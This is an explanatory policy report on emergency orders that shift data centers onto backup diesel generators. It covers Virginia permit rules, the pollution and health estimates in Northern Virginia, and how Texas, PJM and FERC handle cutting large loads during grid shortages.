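Members of Congress have introduced two bills that would narrow the emergency power. The Energy Bills Relief Act would limit it to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, and would make every order expire after 90 days. The October order would easily meet both conditions. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act would let the department delay a plant's retirement only when the grid operator asks and nothing else can meet the emergency. As the Congressional Research Service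 describes them, neither bill settles whether the department can order a customer to run its own generators.

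## Diesel backup generators in Northern Virginia: permits, pollution and health

If the Energy Department orders a data center to run its diesel generators, people who live nearby will breathe the exhaust. In Ashburn, Virginia, 11 data centers with as many as 264 diesel generators stand within half a mile of one elementary school, according to All Virginia News' *Report raises air-quality questions for Ashburn school ringed by 11 data centers* (2026), which summarizes an NBC News investigation. PJM has never ordered a switch to backup power, so nobody has measured the pollution it would cause, and estimates rely on permits, routine tests and computer models.

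### The generators and how often they run

By the end of 2025, Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators with a total capacity of 27 GW, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) cites a Sierra Club investigation that gives the same total for Northern Virginia alone. The total is more likely statewide, because Mountain Media News' *Lawmakers debate how to regulate data centers’ diesel backup generators* reports just over 9,000 generators in Northern Virginia. The statewide total has since passed 13,000, according to *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*, a release by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in the region.

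The 27 GW is nearly four times what Dominion's data centers draw, partly because it includes spares and generators that companies haven't installed yet. It is also more than three-quarters of the Energy Department's 35 GW for the whole country, another sign that the national figure may be too low.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts diesel engines into tiers by how much they pollute. Most of Northern Virginia's backup generators are Tier 2, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Tier 4 engines usually have extra equipment to clean the exhaust. One device injects urea or ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides (NOx) over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water vapor. A second catalyst removes carbon monoxide, and a filter traps soot. NOx irritates the lungs and helps form smog and fine particles (PM2.5). These particles can cause heart and lung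 disease.

The generators run mostly for testing and maintenance, often for 10 to 20 hours a year. In 2023, Virginia's data centers emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed, according to a state report that Han and colleagues cite. VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions* reports that most data centers run their generators about 5 percent of the time. That would be 438 hours a year, which is almost certainly a mistake. A *Washington Post* analysis assumed that the generators run less than an hour a week, according to beSpacific's *As data centers boom, Virginians breathe the exhaust of 10,000 diesel generators*.

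### What counts as an emergency

Federal rules don't limit how long an emergency engine can run in an emergency. They limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year, and the owner can use up to 50 of those hours for certain other purposes. EPA (2025) confirmed that these purposes include supporting the grid for payment, after Duke Energy asked whether one of its demand response programs qualified.

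EPA treats running generators under the Energy Department's emergency orders as emergency use, according to its web page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, last updated on 1 October 2026. Those hours are unlimited and don't count toward the 50-hour allowance. The page refers to the spring and summer orders, but the same reasoning would apply to the October order.

EPA's statement settles only part of what the July order left open, because it doesn't address the annual emissions limits that state permits can also set.

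Virginia has its own definition of an emergency. *Emergency Generator Air Permit Guidelines* (2025), from the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), compares it with the federal one. According to the National Law Review, the state definition covers a loss of power for reasons beyond the owner's control, including a grid failure. A call from PJM does not fit this definition well, because the data center would still have grid power when the call came. The Federal Power Act would probably protect the owner anyway.

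Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) did not previously count outages scheduled by a utility as emergencies, because data centers knew about them in advance. This caused problems for data centers that needed their generators while a utility worked on their connection. DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026) now allows some planned outages to count as emergencies. The guidance took effect on 3 January, after the proposal drew 411 public comments. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* reported an objection from Tyler Demetriou of the Southern Environmental Law Center, who said any increase in running time would increase local pollution.

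EPA may loosen the federal rules further. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to treat large generators at data centers as mobile sources, a category that includes vehicles and portable engines. That could take the generators out of the permit system for fixed sites. In July 2026 EPA also proposed changes to the air permit rules. S&P Global reported that Ohio's regulator supported the discretion this would give it, while Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club said the plan would help silence communities.

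### Virginia's limits for new generators

Virginia's stricter guidance took effect on 9 April 2026, but its new limits apply only to permit applications received from 1 July, according to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). The limits assume that a data center will use the three Tier 4 controls or something equivalent. For emergency engines, the usual NOx limit falls from 6.0 grams per horsepower-hour to 0.60, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* (2026), which describes the proposed version of the guidance.

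Under the proposed guidance, an applicant could argue for weaker controls by showing that its costs were unusually high. The Virginia General Assembly's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026), a state law with the same starting date, is firmer. It forbids DEQ to issue a permit unless every generator's limit is at least as strict as Tier 4 performance. Neither the law nor the guidance requires companies to replace their thousands of older engines.

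Companies hurried to apply under the old limits. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* counted 19 applications, for 2.8 GW of generators, received in the spring before the deadline. Nearly two-thirds came in the last two weeks of June. Google applied on 30 June for 21 generators at a site near a middle school in Chesterfield County, but generators for three more buildings planned there will have to meet the new standard.

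The 19 applications would allow up to 671 tons of NOx a year. Oil & Gas Watch estimates that the new rules could have cut that by more than half. Since the new limit is a tenth of the old one, some of these companies had probably already planned to control NOx.

The cleaner engines may also run more. Virginia restricts Tier 2 generators mostly to emergencies and testing, but Trinity expects companies to register most new generators as non-emergency units, which face fewer restrictions. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter said in February that almost 20 percent of approved generators were already in that category (Hausman, 2026, *Data center backup generators pose growing threat to air quality*). If both engines emitted NOx at their limits, a new one would have to run ten times as long as an old one to emit the same amount.

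### One gigawatt for four hours

Suppose data centers with 1 GW of older generators run them at full power for four hours. One megawatt is 1,341 horsepower, so at the older limit the NOx emissions are:

1,000 MW × 1,341 hp per MW × 4 hours × 6.0 g = 32 million grams

That is about 35 US tons. The estimate excludes generator losses, which would add roughly 5 percent, and assumes that every engine emits exactly its limit.

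Oil & Gas Watch compares the pollution allowed by the 19 applications, including the 671 tons of NOx, to that of a large new gas-fired power plant. At the end of 2024, permits allowed Northern Virginia's generators to emit about 13,000 tons of NOx a year, according to Han and colleagues. According to the state report they cite, the permitted maximum is more than half of what the region emits from all sources. The region therefore emits very roughly 26,000 tons a year, or 70 tons a day, most of it from vehicles.

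| | Older engines | Cleaner engines |
|---|---|---|
| NOx limit, grams per horsepower-hour | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| NOx from 1 GW over four hours | 35 tons | 3.5 tons |
| Share of the region's daily NOx | About 50% | About 5% |
| Time a large new gas plant would take to emit as much | 19 days | 2 days |

For those four hours, the older generators would emit about three times as much NOx as the region's average from everything else.

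The cleaner engines would emit somewhat more NOx than the table shows, because their NOx controls don't work until the exhaust is hot. Under the proposed guidance, injection begins once the catalyst reaches 570°F and the engine is running at 20 percent of full load or more. If the engines took 15 minutes to reach that point, the total would be about 5.5 tons. The controls might be off for half of a 30-minute test. Tier 4 equipment would therefore reduce pollution more in a long emergency than in the short tests that produce most of the emissions now.

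The same calculation shows that the permits allow for little emergency running. At the older limit, 27 GW of generators could run for about 54 hours before emitting 13,000 tons. This is consistent with the state report's warning that a data center could reach its annual limits "within a few days" of an extended outage.

PJM might need much more than 1 GW. In the middle case for its data centers, generating 7.3 GW for three hours would produce about 190 tons of emissions if all the engines were old. That is about a fifth of what Northern Virginia's generators would emit in a year at 7 percent of their permitted total.

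### What the air monitors show

Virginia DEQ has placed sensors around Ashburn and Sterling in response to residents' concerns. Its *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) covers March to early August. Nitrogen dioxide, the part of NOx with a federal air quality standard, averaged 2 to 6 parts per billion (ppb), depending on the site. In 98 percent of hours it was no higher than 20 ppb at any site. The federal one-hour standard is 100 ppb. Carbon monoxide was also far below its limit, and its largest spike came from wildfire smoke in July.

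The sensors aren't accurate enough for legal use, and one at Broad Run High School agreed poorly with the official monitor beside it. But the official monitor also recorded low levels, with 98 percent of hours at or below 14.3 ppb, so the result doesn't depend on the cheaper sensors.

These months included the morning of 22 July, when a fault sent about 4 GW of data center load in Dominion's zone to backup power for up to half an hour. If the engines were mostly Tier 2, they could have emitted up to 17 tons of NOx, about half as much as in the four-hour example. DEQ's charts show no hourly nitrogen dioxide reading much above 40 ppb on any day. The July event is the closest thing to a real test of an ordered switch, and these readings are fairly reassuring. However, there were only six sensors, which may have missed the most polluted places. Diesel exhaust also contains a lot of nitric oxide,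 which may drift away before it turns into nitrogen dioxide.

Even a much worse evening might not violate the federal standard. For each year, regulators take each day's highest hourly reading and use the 98th percentile of those values, which leaves out roughly the seven worst days. They then average the results over three years. An emergency that lasted a few evenings could expose people nearby to high levels without affecting the official result.

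NOx forms ozone in sunlight, so generators running on a hot July afternoon could add to smog in an area that already fails the federal ozone standard. Little ozone would form on an October evening, but calm air can hold the exhaust near the ground.

Stephen Fong, an engineering professor at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), wants the state to monitor the air continuously near the Ashburn school. He calculates that one generator at full power produces more pollution than 100 large trucks do. He points out that the public doesn't know how often the generators run. The bill that became Virginia's new law originally required data centers to notify neighbors and to use batteries as their main backup, but legislators removed both provisions.

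### What the health studies found

The studies of health damage use models to estimate the effects of emissions, based on figures in company reports or permits, rather than counting actual patients or deaths.

*Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026) mapped emissions from 138 data centers but did not estimate deaths. NOx emissions from the generators rose 111 percent between 2015 and 2023. In 2023 they made up 11 percent of NOx emissions from the region's fixed sources, such as power plants. If every data center emitted its permitted maximum, that share would be 74 percent. Individual data centers pollute little, but some neighborhoods near clusters of them had at least as much exposure as they would from Dominion's Possum Point power station. Exposure was linked to lower income and education, but not to race.

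Han and colleagues went further and estimated deaths. They assumed that Virginia's data centers emit 10 percent of their permitted amounts and put the emissions into COBRA, an EPA model. It estimates how pollution spreads from county to county and how much it raises PM2.5, including particles that form from NOx far downwind. It then calculates the extra deaths roughly as follows:

extra deaths = usual deaths × (e^(β × increase in PM2.5) − 1)

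Here β measures how strongly deaths rise with pollution. Han and colleagues use a high value of 0.01133 and a low value of 0.00639, so an increase of one microgram per cubic meter would raise deaths by about 1.1 or 0.6 percent. EPA assumes that no level of pollution is safe, so even a tiny increase spread over millions of people produces some deaths in the model.

The result was 13 to 19 deaths a year across the country, about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms, and a total health cost of $220–300 million. Much of the harm falls outside the counties with the most generators. Fairfax City had the highest cost per household, at about $100, while Loudoun County was tenth, at $30, behind three counties in Maryland. If the generators emitted as much as their permits allow, the national cost would be ten times as high.

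In their analysis for the *Post*, VCU and the University of Washington found at least three deaths a year in the region from 132 data centers. Han and colleagues' estimate is higher partly because they assumed emissions were 10 percent of the permitted total. Reported emissions were 4 to 7 percent, which would reduce their estimate to between 5 and 13 deaths. They also covered the whole state and counted deaths across the country. The two estimates are therefore closer than they first appear, and several deaths a year from routine running seems a reasonable figure.

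Data centers probably do more harm through the power plants that supply them than through their backup generators. Han and colleagues attributed 32 US deaths in 2023 to the generators and 401 to the plants.

Estimates of health effects depend heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to run, as a dispute over one site shows. A study commissioned by the Piedmont Environmental Council estimated that the gas turbines and diesel generators at Vantage's VA2 data center in Sterling would cause 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year if they emitted all that their permit allows. DEQ objected that this overstates actual emissions (Virginia DEQ, 2026). The Council replied that DEQ had asked whether the site complied with the rules, not whether it harmed people's health (Piedmont Environmental Council, 2026). Both points are fair, but the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of backup power elsewhere because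 VA2's turbines were built to supply the site every day.

### Pollution compared with a blackout

The 35 tons of NOx from the four-hour example is about 2.7 percent of the 1,300 tons in Han and colleagues' main estimate. If the harm rises in proportion to NOx and the engines emit the same mix of pollutants, one such evening would cost $6–8 million, and there would be one death for every two or three such evenings. These estimates are rough because the model uses yearly averages and can't account for the wind on a particular night.

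Blackouts can be far deadlier. During the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT cut off as much as 20 GW of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure to cold. Researchers estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout.

But those outages were much longer and larger than the one PJM would have faced in October. One gigawatt serves roughly 600,000 people on PJM's grid. Scaling down New York's deaths by the number of people and hours without power gives an estimate of about one death if that many people lost power for four hours. Rotating the outages on a mild evening would probably cause fewer. A short blackout and four hours of running old diesel engines might therefore cause similar numbers of deaths.

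The blackout looks worse when the comparison includes other losses, such as stopped work, spoiled food and traffic accidents. Planners commonly value lost power at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, so losing 1 GW for four hours would cost about $40 million, five to seven times the estimated health cost of the generators.

PJM would have to call on the generators before knowing whether a blackout was certain. On these figures, running the older engines would be worthwhile if it prevented the blackout at least one time in five. With Tier 4 engines, a chance of a few percent would be enough. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council thinks the Energy Department issues emergency orders too readily, and wants regulators to require batteries for short outages instead. Batteries would avoid the local exhaust, but a two-hour battery couldn't cover all of a four-hour shortage.

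## Standing rules for cutting data centers' grid power: Texas and PJM

An emergency order lasts a few days and leaves open questions such as which data centers have to leave the grid, who can make them do it and who pays. Texas and PJM both tried to settle these questions in advance, Texas through a 2025 statute and PJM through a plan it took to FERC. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, three days before Wright signed the order that let PJM move data centers onto backup power.

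### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, seven months before the Energy Department issued its first backup order. The law requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set standards for new or expanded connections where total demand at one site exceeds 75 MW, according to Blumrosen's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner for developers. The hypothetical 60 MW center in Virginia would be too small for these standards, though PJM would count it as a large load.

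The law gives ERCOT several ways to reduce large customers' demand:

- **Disconnection.** A site that connects after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut it off during load shedding. The law exempts critical gas facilities and some critical industrial customers.
- **Backup generation.** A site must disclose backup generators that can carry at least half its demand but can't send power to the grid. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used all its market services except those that respond to frequency, it can have the utility tell the site to run the generators or use less power.
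- **Paid reductions.** ERCOT must set up a service that buys cuts in demand from large sites before an expected emergency, with at least a day's notice. Joining is voluntary, and the law provides for payment only in this service.

The rule on backup generation resembles the emergency order ERCOT received in January 2026, which also required ERCOT to use up its market services first. But unlike the federal orders, the state law lets a data center choose to slow its computers, as in the Phoenix trial, and burn no diesel.

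Disclosure would also have helped in January, when neither ERCOT nor PJM had a list of backup generators. The Texas list will take years to fill, because the standards cover only new and expanded connections. ERCOT might still need a federal order to call on generators at older sites.

The commission's draft rules of March 2026 dealt largely with money. A developer would have posted $50,000 in security for each megawatt it requested and paid up to $300,000 for studies. It would later have owed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt ($10 million for a 200 MW site), with the security counting toward the fee. It would also have paid the full direct cost of its lines and substation work. Such charges discourage speculative projects, which can leave other customers paying for lines that nobody uses.

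In September, the commission adopted a softer version that dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach the milestones for switching on, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). Texas therefore made it cheaper for data centers to connect but kept its power to cut them off in an emergency.

An earlier case suggests how the compulsory and paid cuts may fit together. In July, the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. The order also limits the site's participation in demand response, as Wilden reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026). Without such a limit, ERCOT could pay the site for a cut it already had to make.

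Texas could put all of this in one law because ERCOT's grid lies within the state and FERC doesn't regulate electricity rates there. Its legislature has authority over the grid operator, the utilities and their retail customers, while no single state has that authority over PJM.

### PJM's plan for new data centers

PJM filed its plan, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, on 13 August. A new data center could connect without bringing enough new supply to cover its demand, but PJM could have the uncovered part of that demand cut when supplies ran short. The plan applied to sites of 50 MW or more entering service after 1 June 2027, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. Affiliated buildings within a mile of each other could count as one site, so a company couldn't easily avoid the rule by splitting up a campus.

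PJM can't switch off individual sites itself, so it would have told utilities how much to cut. Data centers with generators could have switched to backup power, while the rest would have had to shut down or slow their computers.

The cuts would have come much earlier than under the federal orders. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places them at EEA 1, before any call on pre-emergency demand response, while compulsory backup generation comes at EEA 3. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* described the plan as turning the emergency authority into an established mechanism. PJM would probably have used the plan far more often than the federal orders. By mid-October 2026, it had called on demand response on nine days that year. If the plan had already covered enough data centers, they could have faced cuts on most of those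 days.

Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, said in an affidavit that PJM would cut demand only when actual conditions required it. He described the plan as a step PJM could take "prior to impacting existing customers."

PJM proposed to pay data centers for the cuts, at up to half the rate it charges capacity suppliers that fail to deliver. A data center could waive the payment, and some companies might have done so because of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to shield other customers from the costs of large loads.

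A data center could avoid the cuts by arranging new capacity, which PJM called "Bring Your Own New Capacity." The capacity had to add to PJM's supply, so a contract with an existing nuclear plant didn't qualify, because it would leave other customers with less power. The new capacity's owner generally had to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive years and accept whatever price the auction set.

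Starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM also planned to buy no capacity for uncovered new demand. This would have kept these data centers from raising the capacity price for everyone else, and it gave PJM a reason to cut their power first.

### Why FERC rejected it

FERC's main objection was that the plan intruded on the states' authority over retail customers, who include most data centers.

According to T&D World, FERC was troubled that some provisions placed obligations directly on new large loads, that others appeared to dictate which retail customers would lose power, and that the payment for cuts appeared to "establish a retail rate."

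To leave room for the states, PJM proposed that they and the utilities identify the affected sites and decide how to share the retail costs. But the plan had already made the most important choice, which was that new data centers without supply would have their power cut before everyone else.

PJM could argue that no data center was forced to accept the cuts, because data centers could bring new capacity instead. That argument is strongest for companies that can get a power plant built. A company facing a wait of several years for turbines or permits could only accept the cuts or not connect.

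FERC also found that the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads. The Federal Power Act forbids only undue discrimination, so PJM needed to justify the difference in treatment. The plan would have subjected a new 60 MW data center without its own supply to cuts, but not 60 MW of new houses or an older data center of the same size, even though they use just as much power on an evening when supply is short. PJM's best answer is that data centers account for nearly all the growth in demand it forecast between 2024 and 2030, about 30 of 32 GW.

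*Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that FERC kept two small pieces of the filing. One was the registry of large loads, which PJM was due to start on 12 October, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Utilities must report sites of 50 MW or more. PJM proposed to record each site's location, peak demand, planned growth, backup generation and fuel, and to share the data confidentially with states and utilities.

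The registry should make an emergency order easier to carry out, because PJM should then know which sites have generators. It doesn't give PJM any power to cut a site off.

### Why the Energy Department could act three days later

PJM filed its plan under Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which requires FERC to review proposed rates and terms of service. The Federal Register (2026) lists the August filing as a "205(d) Rate Filing." FERC must decide whether such terms are just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination, and it can't use them to regulate retail service.

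The Energy Secretary used Section 202(c), which allows the temporary measures that would best meet an emergency. The Secretary doesn't have to show that a four-day order treats new and old data centers alike or would make a good permanent rule. FERC was applying a different test, so its decision doesn't settle whether Section 202(c) covers customers' own generators.

| | Texas law | PJM's rejected plan | October order |
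|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | New or expanded, above 75 MW | New, 50 MW or more, without enough new supply | Large sites with backup generation, old or new |
| Timing of compulsory cuts | After ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | EEA 1, before demand response | EEA 3, or as a last resort before it |
| Payment for compulsory cuts | None set | Up to half of a penalty rate | None set; owners can seek recovery at FERC |
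| Duration | Permanent | Until the site has enough new capacity | Four days |

The two decisions are legally compatible but awkward for PJM. It can't adopt a lasting rule for new data centers with a known price and published terms, but it can obtain a compulsory rule for new and existing ones with no set price. Under the October order, PJM could have moved data centers with generators off the grid before any household lost power. Fox 32 Chicago told readers that PJM couldn't single out data centers before homes in an emergency, which was true under PJM's own tariff but not under the order.

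State action could make the federal orders less necessary. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, called on state regulators to set clear rules for which customers lose power first. If Virginia adopted such a rule, the Energy Department would also find it harder to defend its orders under the D.C. Circuit's test, which requires reason to believe that the state won't act in time. The department's case would get stronger with each shortage if the states did nothing.

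### Who should leave the grid first

The case for compulsory cuts is that data centers with backup power would lose less than households. A data center with working generators can leave the grid for three hours and keep its servers running, while a family in a blackout usually has no backup. Rosner agreed that data centers not serving critical functions should lose grid power before ordinary customers. Compulsory cuts also give PJM a known reduction in demand, while a voluntary program provides only as much as customers have signed up for.

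Data center companies can reply that size is a poor guide to importance, since some sites host hospital or emergency systems. They can also object to losing power because of the year they connected, especially if they pay the same rates as everyone else. That objection would be weaker if PJM bought no capacity for a site and the site didn't have to pay for any. An unpredictable duty to cut demand could also make a new site harder to finance.

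Voluntary programs suit these companies because data center operators know what an interruption would cost. A company training a model could agree to pause for a modest payment, while a payment processor might refuse almost any price. PJM could then get the cheapest cuts first.

Judging by fuel costs, the payment needn't be enormous. At 70 gallons per megawatt-hour and an assumed $4 a gallon, diesel would cost $280 per megawatt-hour. A data center paying the grid price of $1,733 per megawatt-hour reached at one point on 13 October would have saved a lot of money by switching to diesel. One on a fixed retail rate would have saved much less, and many older generators don't have permits to run just to save money.

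Consumer advocates have a strong argument that if data centers cause the shortage, households shouldn't have to pay them to relieve it. Tom's Hardware reported that PJM's market monitor attributed a 75.5 percent rise in regional power costs to data center demand. PJM's plan only partly addressed this objection, by capping the payment and letting companies waive it.

Rosner would use compulsory cuts only after PJM had exhausted voluntary demand response, the reverse of the sequence in PJM's plan. Rosner's sequence seems better where the voluntary program is large and quick, because it interrupts fewer customers against their will. But it would interrupt other customers, including some factories or shops, before a new data center that had brought no supply.

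The states' best argument for deciding this themselves is that they already regulate retail service and can judge which local sites are critical. The American Public Power Association also reported in July that PJM had acknowledged it can't assign retail costs to individual data centers. But the states share PJM's grid, and without coordination, a state that protects its data centers from cuts would use up reserves that its neighbors also need. That state would still bear some of the consequences, because under its manual PJM can't black out one zone merely to cover another's shortage of capacity.

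Utilities would have to carry out whatever rule the states and PJM chose. They have good reason to want the states and PJM to agree beforehand, because otherwise PJM could give a utility an instruction that conflicts with the utility's duty under state law to serve a customer.

### New supply and who pays for it

Neither kind of cut adds a power plant. Requiring data centers to bring new supply comes closer to addressing the cause of the long-term shortage, and it makes the companies whose demand is growing pay for that supply.

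PJM's market monitor wanted a stricter rule and filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it couldn't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026, RTO Insider reported, because the monitor hadn't shown that PJM's existing rules were unlawful. FERC noted that PJM must identify capacity shortages but doesn't have to solve them. It also acknowledged that the complaint raised very important issues.

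The practical problem with requiring new supply is that a data center may be ready years before its power plant. In August, PJM accepted 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW for study, but that doesn't mean most will be built soon. Projects totaling another 51 GW already had signed agreements, and PJM said many of them had stalled or were moving slowly because of permitting and supply chain problems.

New supply would also have only partly solved the problem in October. A third of PJM's fleet was out. If the same share of the new plants had been out, data centers that brought 3 GW of capacity would have had about 2 GW running and might still have needed a way to reduce demand.

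PJM's other approach was to buy the missing supply through a one-time auction for up to 6,831 MW. It proposed contracts of up to 15 years and capped the average price at $555 per megawatt-day. Buying the full amount at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or roughly $20 for each person in PJM's region.

FERC accepted much of this design on 29 September but suspended it for five months, mainly because it had doubts about who would pay. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), FERC worried that PJM's measure of growth in each area could miss data centers already in its baseline forecast. Customers in areas with little growth might then pay for supply that data centers elsewhere needed.

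The Energy Department sided with FERC on 7 October, five days before the emergency order. In a filing quoted in Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026), it wrote that large loads, "not American households or other business ratepayers," must pay for the generation they require. The department's backup orders apply that principle less clearly, because they don't settle who would reimburse a data center for its diesel.

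Consumer advocates from five states also wanted protection from the cost of power lines. In July, they argued that FERC's order for PJM to improve its large load rules had not addressed who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

Utilities also objected to the auction's collateral requirement. PJM wanted the companies that supply retail customers to post $1.5 million for each megawatt, or about $10 billion for the full amount. FERC found that PJM hadn't justified the figure.

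PJM planned to submit a revised version by 29 October. Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026), citing analysts at Jefferies, reported that the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original target, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads. A change that large in three months is a good reason to make data centers commit money before PJM buys power for them. 15-year contracts for the original amount could also have left customers paying for plants they didn't need.

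### PJM's November filing

On 16 November, PJM proposed a voluntary way to connect data centers that can reduce their demand. It would offer three new transmission services with limits on how much power a site can take from the grid, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026):

- Interim service lets a site connect before the necessary network upgrades are finished. The site accepts cuts until then.
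- Firm contract demand guarantees service up to an agreed amount, and the site has to stay within it.
- Non-firm contract demand lets a site use the network when there is room, with no guarantee.

Rosner explained the bargain in an earlier statement on data centers built beside power plants. If a data center contracts for 100 MW of firm service, PJM plans transmission and buys capacity for only those 100 MW. If it chooses non-firm service, PJM plans no extra transmission and buys no capacity for it, and the data center bears the risk of losing grid power.

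PJM would cut power to data centers on the interim and non-firm services at nearly the same point in a shortage as under the plan FERC rejected. In June, FERC had agreed that PJM should cut these customers before it calls on pre-emergency demand response, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). The important difference is that customers choose a transmission service that comes with interruptions, instead of PJM imposing them on a whole class of retail customers. FERC also claims exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service to large loads, as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) explains. That gives this proposal a stronger legal basis than PJM had in August.

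To qualify for the service, a site would have to show that it can reduce its demand within five minutes, whereas PJM allows 15 minutes for compulsory backup generation. Software like that tested in Phoenix would have to cut power three times as fast as the utilities there required. A site that failed to obey once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. FERC had rejected an earlier version that ended service after one failure. FERC also wants equipment that physically limits what a site can draw, because penalties alone may not be enough. Texas reached a similar conclusion when it required disconnection equipment.

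The filing would also speed up connections. PJM would study data centers and new power plants together in a one-year process, Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). The registry would set a baseline for each existing site, and PJM would have to study any increase above it.

Other grid operators have proposed different terms. The Southwest Power Pool proposed a service that cuts off a site's grid power whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. The average price on PJM's grid was about $73 in the first half of 2026, so a site there on the same terms would probably have been without grid power much of the time. New England's operator would require customers with firm service to bring new supply, so FERC will have to consider a supply requirement again only months after rejecting PJM's.

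PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days and wants the new services to start on 16 March 2027, more than two years earlier than it had first proposed. Applications for the faster connection process would open later, in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM will still need a new emergency order to make data centers switch to their generators in the winter of 2026–27.
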